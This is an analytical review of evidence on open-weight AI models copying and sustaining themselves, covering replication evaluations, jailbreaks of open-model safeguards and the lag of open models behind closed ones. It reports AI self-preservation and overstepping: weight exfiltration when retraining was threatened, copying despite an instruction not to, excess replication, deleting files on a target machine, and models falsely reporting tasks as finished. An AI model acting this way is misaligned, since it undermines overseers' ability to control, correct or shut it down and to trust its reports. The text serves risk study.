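# Practical bottlenecks for open-weight models copying and sustaining themselves on commodity infrastructure

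## What would a model have to do to copy and sustain itself?

In AI safety research, self-replication means that an AI model produces a working copy of itself on another machine without a person carrying out the steps. Researchers worry that the copies could outlast an attempt to switch off the original. A model kept on a company's own servers would first have to copy its files off them, but an open-weight model skips that step because its developer has already published the files for anyone to download. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, writes that a company running a very large model in a data centre can watch it and shut it down, while no company decides where a downloaded model runs.

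Downloading is the easy part. To keep running on ordinary computers, a model also needs machines powerful enough to run it, a way to get onto them, usually some money, and a way to stay up once people start removing it. Several models have made working copies of themselves in laboratories under simplified conditions, but the evidence that any of them could keep this up elsewhere is much weaker. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative", their weakest rating, because the two relevant studies pointed in opposite directions. The rating measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and it covers models only up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

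### Files and working copies

A language model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. The weights are saved as files that take up anything from a few gigabytes to several hundred or more, and they do nothing by themselves. To get output, someone has to load them into a computer's memory, usually that of one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), and run a program that computes the text piece by piece, a process called inference. Inference produces only text, so to act, a model also needs an agent harness, which is software that carries out the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and lets it continue over many steps.

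A replica is a complete copy of the system running on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly defines self-replication as deploying a "complete, functional replica", with weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision.

Copying a model's files may take only one command and some time, but the copy won't run if the receiving machine has too little memory or the wrong software. Tests that check only for signs of a working copy can miss this kind of failure. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI had GPT-4o try to set up an open-weight model on a rented server. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but staff who looked more closely found that they had failed. In one, GPT-4o had started the right kind of web server but never got output from a language model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and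 Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) counted a run as successful only if the copy answered requests, and they treated whether the copy could start the next round itself as a stricter test.

Some agents could spread without copying model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few small text files and rely on a model running elsewhere. The files are trivial to copy, but whoever runs the model can disable every copy by cutting off its access, which wouldn't work on a replica that runs its own weights.

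### The requirements in order

To copy itself, an open-weight model would first need its weights, which it could download. It would then need a machine with enough memory to hold them, or several machines that could split them.

The model then needs access to such a machine. It can rent one, which requires an account, a means of payment and often an identity check, and it must keep paying for as long as the replica runs. It can instead break into someone else's machine and avoid rent, but the owner may notice that the machine is busy, and then the model has to find another.

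Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, wrote down the condition for an agent that pays its own way. Over some period, say a week, it needs

R ≥ C

where R is the revenue it can expect and C is everything it spends: inference, server rental and storage, paid tools, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. That last item is easy to overlook. An agent that botches half its jobs has to cover the botched ones out of the other half.

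The last requirement is to survive after discovery. According to Qu and colleagues, this means new copies must appear faster than other people take them down. A hypothetical example shows how much the removal rate matters. Suppose each replica sets up a new one every ten days on average and lasts twenty days before somebody removes it. Each day the population gains about 10% and loses about 5%, so it doubles in roughly two weeks. If defenders speed up and the average replica lasts only seven days, the daily loss rises to about 14% and the population halves about every sixteen days, even though the model is just as capable as before.

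*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, similarly divides the problem into four parts: obtaining weights, replicating onto computing hardware, obtaining resources (money or computing power) and persistence. Open-weight models mostly avoid the first part because their weights are already public, so the other three matter more.

### Whether it could, and whether it would

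Everything in that list concerns capability, or whether a model could replicate if it tried. Propensity, or whether it would try, is a separate question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several of the underlying capabilities as improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". The measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues point out that AISI reported no spontaneous attempt in that time.

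Models sometimes attempt to copy themselves when researchers build a situation that invites it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after training on documents indicating that the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. The propensity can therefore exist, at least in a staged setting with a strong trigger, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often it would arise in ordinary use.

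The two are also hard to measure separately, because a model that avoids a task looks much like one that cannot do it. AISI saw some models report finishing tasks they had not started, and others refuse after identifying the environment as a simulation. One open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested refused in 77 of 124 runs. They excluded refusals from their success rates, which is right for measuring capability, but it means the rates show only how often a model succeeds when it does not refuse.

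How much a model's propensity to replicate matters depends on who starts the process. A person who deliberately releases a self-replicating agent supplies the motive, the harness, the first machine and the first money, and restarts the agent whenever it stalls. Refusals offer little protection in this case, since anyone who holds an open model's weights can train the refusals away. Without a person's help, a model acting on its own initiative must already be running in a harness that gives it enough freedom, must want to leave (or act as if it did), and must get its first copy running before its operator notices. If its weights are not public, it must also copy them out or recreate them, and Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised hardware at the destination. An open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, but the other requirements still apply. After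 the first few copies, the two cases are much more alike, because the agents need the same memory, run up the same bills and face the same defenders.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes tests in which models spread across a small simulated network. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. The first two objections are fair if someone takes the tests as evidence that models will spread unprompted. They matter little for judging the risk of deliberate release, because a malicious person would also launch the program and tell it to spread. The missing password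 is a more serious problem because it makes the task easier in both cases.

### The 2023 ARC Evals report

Much of this vocabulary comes from a report by ARC Evals, a research group now called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) coined "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a set of abilities that includes acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to new challenges. They deliberately did not require escape from the developer, so the concept also applies to open-weight models. They tested whether models could do these things, not whether they were inclined to.

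"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents on twelve tasks. The agents were built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, each with a simple harness, or scaffolding. All four could search a computer's files for a password. Two could place a phone call through an online service, two could look up a fact on Wikipedia, and one could list the most-read BBC articles of the day.

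No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which were counting the dogs in a picture, identifying recent hires at a company, creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a new language-model agent, making the agent restart whenever its machine did, extending the length of text a small model could handle, and carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer. The agents often made some progress and then failed on a small problem that the rules did not allow a human to fix.

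Kinniment and colleagues did not offer these results as a ceiling, and they were right not to. Within their own tests, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more tasks than an earlier version of the same model. Soon afterwards an independent programmer wrote a home-made GPT-4 agent which, according to *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, completed all four of the tasks that the original agents had managed and created the Bitcoin wallet as well. (The programmer could edit the agent's commands before they ran, so the comparison is a loose one.)

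Later models have done much more. By April 2025 the best of the seven that AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks, with ten tries at each. In 2026 open-weight models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and left working copies there. No agent tested in 2023 could set up an open-weight model on a server, but in Zhou and Freeman's tests a small model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware.

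### Why chains of steps break

For a time between 2023 and 2026, models could complete most of the steps in replicating themselves but not the full task. GPT-4o is the clearest example. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that it completed individual substeps, such as logging in to a remote machine, in most runs but scored 0% on the replication tasks across 100 trials.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps explains much of this. If a model must complete five steps in a row and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps, the chance falls to 11%. A modest improvement to 95% per step more than doubles the chance of completing five steps, to 77%.

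For this reason, AISI concludes that a model that fails some of the component tests probably cannot replicate, but not that a model that passes them all can. Allowing ten tries makes a pass weaker evidence still. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 7% of single tries has an even chance of at least one success in ten. With that success rate on each of five steps and one try at each, it would complete all five about once in 600,000 runs.

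Outside a test, however, nobody limits the number of tries. The imagined model, with its 33% chance of getting through all five steps, would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 98% chance in ten. Import AI (August 2026), a newsletter, made a similar point about a study of an AI worm, which is a program that uses a model to spread from machine to machine. The worm was resilient even though a full attack worked only about 37% of the time.

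Two things limit how far repetition helps. Each attempt takes time and money, and on somebody else's network each failure gives the owner another chance to notice. Repetition also helps only if the attempts are at least partly independent. If a model always makes the same mistake, or a provider rejects every customer without valid documents, the hundredth attempt will fail like the first.

### Telling a lasting obstacle from a temporary one

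An unreliable chain therefore offers little protection in the long run. A robust bottleneck is an obstacle that remains as models become more capable, unless something outside the model also changes. Three questions help identify robust bottlenecks.

An obstacle that shrinks as models improve only delays self-replication, and unreliability over long tasks is shrinking. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task an agent can complete by itself has been doubling roughly every four months, whatever mix of scale and better training explains the trend. Qu and colleagues now seem too confident in listing reliability over long tasks among the barriers "not resolved by scaling alone", on the grounds that small early errors build up over many steps.

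Obstacles that depend on defenders can stop even very capable models, but only where the defenders act. In 2025, every model failed AISI's simulated identity check, partly because the models handled images poorly. AISI expected better image generators to change that result. Against a stronger model, the protection would depend on how strictly real providers check identity. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. That protection depends on the monitoring, and plenty of networks have none.

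Some bottlenecks are physical or economic. However capable a model is, it can't run on a machine with too little memory, and renting a GPU costs money. These limits are the hardest for a model to get around, but they loosen over time. Hardware gets cheaper, and each time a smaller model matches what a larger one could do, more machines can host a capable replica.

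## Does publishing the weights remove the first obstacle?

Publishing the weights does remove the first obstacle, because anyone, including an agent with an internet connection, can download an open-weight model from a public hosting site. A closed model would have to get very large files past its developer's security. Hugging Face runs the best-known hosting site and, in comments to the US government, called itself the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems (Hugging Face, 2024).

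The hosting site matters mainly for the first copy. After that, any machine that holds the weights, including one running a replica, can supply the next copy, even if the site deletes the files.

### What the developer gives up

Two events in June 2026 show the difference between closed and open weights. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The next day, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware.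 Z.ai cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, even if it shuts down its own service.

When a developer withdraws an open-weight model, it only takes down the download page. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working, because the model doesn't need to contact its developer to run, and anyone who has the files can post them again. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses turn up, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

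Somebody can still stop any particular replica. *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights divide control among the organisation that trains a model, the site that hosts it, the teams that adapt it and the companies that build it into products. When a replica runs by itself, whoever controls the machine has the power to shut it down. That might be a cloud company with a security team, or the owner of a hacked computer who doesn't know the model is there.

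### Refusals in a model anyone can change

AISI found that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, so this training is a weak barrier in a downloadable model. Other common safeguards, such as monitoring, request filters and user bans, work only where the developer controls access.

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026, to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to screen or monitor anything.

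The training did not hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other open models. AISI writes that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

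All of these tests concerned cyberattacks, so they are better evidence about breaking into machines than about the other steps of replication. Refusal training may still help prevent accidents, since someone who downloads a model for ordinary work has no reason to remove that training.

### What the download leaves out

Publication makes the weights available, but the model still needs a machine that can run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, far too many for an ordinary home computer to hold in memory. The agent harness is a smaller obstacle because, as Brookings points out, anyone can build one for an open-weight model.

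Training data is usually missing too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the recipe for its data. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without that recipe, but a replica can run on the finished weights, and people can train those weights further.

Most importantly, the developers of the strongest models keep their weights private, so an open-weight replica would lag somewhat behind those models in ability.

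### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first matched an open model's score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used external data to put the lag at four to eight months.

Newer measurements cover different abilities. The research group Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, each compared general capability using an index that combines many tests. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared skill at cyberattacks. Mozilla measured the length of task a model can complete.

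| Source | Date | Ability compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure is a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. Both figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the closed developers' real lead could be longer.

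The lag also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on AISI's short cyber tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests and could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. Self-replication also requires a long series of steps, so the lag of almost seven months is probably the better guide to it.

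It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's tests show the cyber lag narrowing from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a general lag of three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in May 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. Raschka's longer series gives little support for that projection. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Several releases in between lagged by more.

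### Why a lag only delays

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, people can download a model in July with an ability that a closed model gained in January. Something close to this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights were public, also had strong abilities of this kind.

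The defenders used the months in between to prepare, so AISI calls the gap "preparation time". The protection it gives depends on how many organisations fix their systems before it ends.

A lag in average scores can also hide occasional successes. In their July test, UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. An open model well behind the frontier may still succeed often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

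Whether open models' lag behind closed ones matters in the long run depends on the obstacle. Getting a model running on a given machine will be no harder next year than it is now, so once open models can do it reliably, it won't matter that closed models do it better. The small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests already managed it on most of the hardware they tried. Evading defenders could get harder, because defenders can improve too. If they always have models six months ahead of the attacker's, the lag could be a lasting handicap for an open-weight replica, but only on machines whose owners use those better models.

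### What developers and hosting sites can still do

A developer loses most of its control once it releases the weights, so the most useful measures come before then. One is to offer the model as a service and let outsiders test it before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on July 23. Moonshot later published the weights, so the testing gave defenders a warning but did not keep the model private. Such testing is not routine. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks apparently does not cover open models.

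Staged release goes a step further. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing these risks. They probably were, but two weeks is not long for organisations that take months to update their software. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or changed the model after release.

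Hosting sites can remove files, ask users to register and count downloads. Their records can show how quickly a model is spreading and who downloaded it from that site, but not where a copy is running or how many further copies people have made. Lawfare reported that the US government was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could make new models harder to find, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

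### The case for open release, and the reply

Open-weight models have advantages. AISI notes that people can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change without notice, and that some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants, even without a signal. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to the models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

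Supporters also argue that open models strengthen defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on American models blocked the work. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

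Few of the critics want a general ban. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be "a terrible idea" but that their developers should have to reduce risks to the same standard as everyone else. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The main disagreement is over the small number of models that are good at attacking computers. A cassava model doesn't need that skill, but Hugging Face's investigators did, which makes the trade-off harder than either side tends to admit.

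Governments could still restrict future releases. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both Washington and Beijing had signalled limits, although Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Restrictions could delay public access to the next generation of abilities beyond the present few months. But for models already released, no later decision by a developer or a government can make access to the weights a bottleneck again.

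## How well do models copy themselves when the machine is provided?

When researchers provide a suitable machine and a way to log in, even open-weight models from 2024 can copy themselves onto it, though not reliably. The best succeeded in seven of ten tries. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so copying onto a prepared machine is probably no longer much of an obstacle. It is less clear what these results imply about self-replication in the wild, because the tests differ in what the researchers supplied, what the model copied, and whether anyone told it to.

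### The Fudan tests

The best-known experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models against a fairly demanding standard. The running system had to create another with the same functions, without human help, and the new one had to keep working independently of the original. Some attempts took more than 30 steps of planning and action.

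A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, with ten runs each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They focused on open-weight models because a "copy" of a closed model would still depend on its developer's servers.

The researchers gave each agent login details for a simulated cloud service, which provided a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate machine. The container could use one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The agent also started with a folder holding its own weights, its harness and scripts for starting the model. It had no instructions for putting these together, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. The new container ran on the same physical server as the agent's own, so the files never had to cross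 the internet.

A run counted as a success if the model and its harness were running in the new container and answered a greeting from a tester. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

The paper's abstract reports that 11 of the 32 models succeeded at least once, but its discussion section gives the number as nine. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, succeeded in 70% of runs, as did a Mistral model almost four times its size. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

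Each model had only ten runs. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the ranking of the better models means little. A model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of about one in four, so the count of eleven is better read as a minimum.

More capable models succeeded more often at copying themselves. A model's success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with its average score on LiveBench, a general test of language models, and no model scoring below 39 succeeded. The more capable models failed less mostly because they recovered better from obstacles, such as missing software or a command that didn't work. Llama 3.3 70B got past around 90% of the obstacles it met.

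Pan and colleagues also set up obstacles on the target machine for one model, Qwen2.5-72B, by removing software it needed, blocking the network connections it would normally use, or leaving too little disk space. The model found a way round each problem, in one case by deleting files already on the target. The researchers describe successful runs but give no success rates for this experiment, so it shows that adaptation is possible but not how often it works.

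### Copying that nobody asked for

In the main Fudan test, the researchers told the model to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents an ordinary job in which making copies would help. It tested 21 models, counting a model twice if it was run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran each one ten times in two situations.

Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed by the same software, and had permission to start more copies of itself there. In one situation, the service received too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Neither set of instructions mentioned replication.

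A run counted as a replication if the agent started at least one working copy. Zhang and colleagues also measured the overuse rate, the share of runs in which an agent made more copies than the job required. Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 models overshot at least once. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every run, but Qwen overshot in all ten and Claude in none. When the copies were disappearing, Claude Sonnet 4 overshot in nine of ten runs and Qwen2.5-72B in none. It is hard to call either model cautious or reckless on this evidence, because their behavior depended on the situation.

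These results are some evidence about propensity, but weaker evidence than the paper's comparison with Agent Smith in *The Matrix* suggests. Starting more copies is the normal remedy for an overloaded service. In the second situation, the agent completed the task only if it set up a separate group of at least three copies that the process removing the originals could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten runs. This resembles an escape, but the copies stayed on the same cluster, and the agent had been told to keep the service running. A simpler explanation than a wish to survive is that it did its job too zealously.

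It would be more worrying if models copied themselves after being told not to. Zhang and colleagues repeated the heavy-load test with four models, adding an instruction not to consume any of the cluster's resources. With this ban, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten runs, down from nine. When it was also warned that failure would mean shutdown, it copied itself in three. They interpret this as survival pressure overriding a constraint, but one extra run in ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten runs despite the ban and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped.

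Some failures were mundane. GPT-4o tried to scale up a service that did not exist, and Qwen3-8B scaled up someone else's service because its name came first alphabetically. Llama 3.3 70B could copy itself when Pan and colleagues asked it to, but in the heavy-load test it recognised the problem every time and never made a copy.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports describe the same line of work. The July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* introduced the heavy-load test. The February 2026 version covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and adds the scenario in which copies keep disappearing. It also summarises the earlier findings that larger models in a family copied themselves more and that models which reasoned explicitly tended to show more restraint. Several people worked on both the February 2026 version and Zhang and colleagues'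 paper, so neither independently confirms the other.

The Fudan group reports one case that looks closer to a spontaneous escape. The researchers asked an agent to read a notice about an upgrade and to try to keep the system running through it. The notice said the upgrade would permanently shut down the agent's old version, and the agent copied itself to another server. As in the cluster tests, the agent's reason for copying itself came mostly from its instructions. These results don't contradict AISI's finding of no spontaneous attempts, since AISI was looking for copying without such instructions.

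### Copies that leave the weights behind

Some research on self-replication does not involve copying a model's weights. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, with one attempt at each. The researchers supplied containers and, by default, unrestricted use of the command line. The easiest task was to copy the agent's code into the folder it was already in. Three others were to start a process on the same machine, keep one running in the background, and schedule a program to restart. Only the fifth required a copy in a different container.

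The models passed 26 of the 40 attempts, or 65%. They copied the agent's code rather than their own weights, and the containers' 2 gigabytes of memory and 1 gigabyte of disk space were far too little for the weights of models like these. The benchmark therefore provides some evidence of whether an agent can handle files and background processes, but very little of whether a model can move itself. Its overall score is also a questionable measure of ability because it rewards speed and economy so heavily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite also passing all five.

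*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) studies a quite different kind of replication, despite its title. In the main experiments, the "genome" that each model passes on is the text of a short computer program rather than a set of trained weights. The simplest program is 1,791 bytes long, about a page of typing. Running the program creates a new model and trains it from scratch on the program's own text until the model can reproduce that text. A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, then runs whatever the new model has written, and the cycle repeats.

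The simplest model had about 1.2 million weights and learned only its own program. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every copying error was fatal, since almost any random change to a program breaks it. In a separate experiment, selection raised the share of exact copies in a population of poor copiers from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. When asked, five of nine leading models and two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights could write a working genome of this kind.

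That is a real result about evolution, but these tiny models could not rent a server or do anything else useful. So Hintze also tried the method on a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights. The parent generated text, and an untrained child learned from it. Training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU, and the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

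Copying the weight file takes far fewer resources and loses nothing. In another experiment, Hintze had tiny models copy their weights with small random changes, and the populations mostly deteriorated, stalled, or evolved to stop making changes. An open-weight model trying to stay in operation would have little reason to use anything but an exact copy. The paper is better evidence on whether language models could evolve than on how easily existing ones could spread.

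### What tests of separate steps miss

AISI's RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately. AISI reports that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60%, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These results cover simplified tasks from 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, with ten runs per task. Where possible, AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies.

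These figures are old. The 60% figure predates every open-weight model released in 2026, so current models would probably score higher. The AI Security Institute promised regular editions of the report in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but in October 2026 its home page still linked to the first one.

The leading models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating onto a machine and staying there. Weaker models copied themselves successfully in the Fudan tests, but their task was easier. Pan and colleagues provided the scripts for starting the model and required only a reply to a greeting, while the AI Security Institute says that the models it tested struggled to set up robust deployments. A success rate for "replication" therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the work the testers had already done.

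Component tests can make models look readier than they are because nothing has to carry over from one step to the next. An account that passes the test for opening accounts might not have enough credit to rent the server in the next test. AISI notes that in the real world, a model would also have to complete the whole sequence undetected. A model can also pass a single step without really completing it, as GPT-4o sometimes did. OpenAI likewise found major parts missing from runs in which its o1 models had apparently passed replication tasks. According to its report, as quoted by Pan and colleagues, the model had in several cases installed an easier model than the one specified.

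These tests can also make models look less ready than they are. One reason is a weak harness. AISI found that in late 2024 the best harnesses built by outsiders raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. Limits on time and attempts can have the same effect. A small model that needed 45 minutes to copy itself would have failed the Fudan test, and SOCK allowed only one try at each task.

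Pan and colleagues argue that this explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind found so little ability to replicate in models stronger than the ones Pan's team tested. In their view, the companies had not drawn out what the models could do. They may be partly right, and they are certainly right that the companies published too little detail for anyone to check. But Pan's team did not run the companies' models in its own harness, and its tasks differed from theirs. A better harness and an easier task would both raise scores, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

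The Fudan test runs end-to-end from logging in to getting a reply, so it leaves no gaps between the steps in that range. It omits finding the machine, paying for it and keeping it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat obtaining resources as a separate ability. That is a reasonable experimental design, but the 70% figure does not measure the chance of replicating from nothing.

### Does it count as self-replication?

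The obvious objection to these experiments is that copying software to another machine and starting it is ordinary system administration, which a short script could do more reliably than any of the models tested. If a model does this because someone told it to, calling the result self-replication may make it sound more sinister than it is. Kurtzer raised a similar objection to Zhou and Freeman's tests, complaining that the researchers had told the programs to spread.

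Pan and colleagues reply that the task is "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the agent has to work out what it consists of, find out what the new machine lacks, fix whatever goes wrong and leave a copy that runs by itself, all without being given the steps. The copy has the same abilities as the original, so it could in principle repeat the process.

How well that reply works depends on the test, because the same word covers very different things.

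| Test | What the copy contained | Where it went | Told to make a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Weights and harness | Another container on the same server | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights and harness for open models, harness only for closed ones | The same cluster | No |
| Raizada and colleagues | Agent code | The same container, or a neighbouring one in one task | Yes |
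| Hintze (main experiments) | A program that trains a new model | A new folder in a sandbox | Yes |

The objection is strongest against the cluster tests, where an agent could make a copy with one standard command and leave the rest to the management software. The agent's decision to make more copies is the interesting part of those tests, not its skill in making them. Pan and colleagues' agents had to do much more themselves, but they don't meet AISI's definition of self-replication, which requires making new copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so".

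The distinction matters less for deliberate release. A person could script the copying for identical machines without the model's help. The model becomes useful when the machines differ, or when something breaks after the person has stopped monitoring them. So the experiments with missing software and full disks are better evidence of the practical danger than the 70% figure, though they received much less attention. Unfortunately, they covered only one model.

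Pan and colleagues also say that AI systems have crossed a "red line", though there is more than one version of that line. They cite a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They have a fair case under that wording, because their models needed no assistance once they had the machine and the instruction.

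The AI companies' early safety frameworks required more than copying. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, as Pan and colleagues quote it, gave its highest risk rating, "critical", to a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". A model could also reach that rating by getting its own weights past the company's security or by doing AI research entirely by itself. Anthropic's early version of the concept included whether a model could make meaningful progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human intervention. A model that copies itself between two containers on a laboratory server falls well short of OpenAI's standard for replication, because it has earned nothing and nobody has tried to remove it.

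## What hardware does a working copy need?

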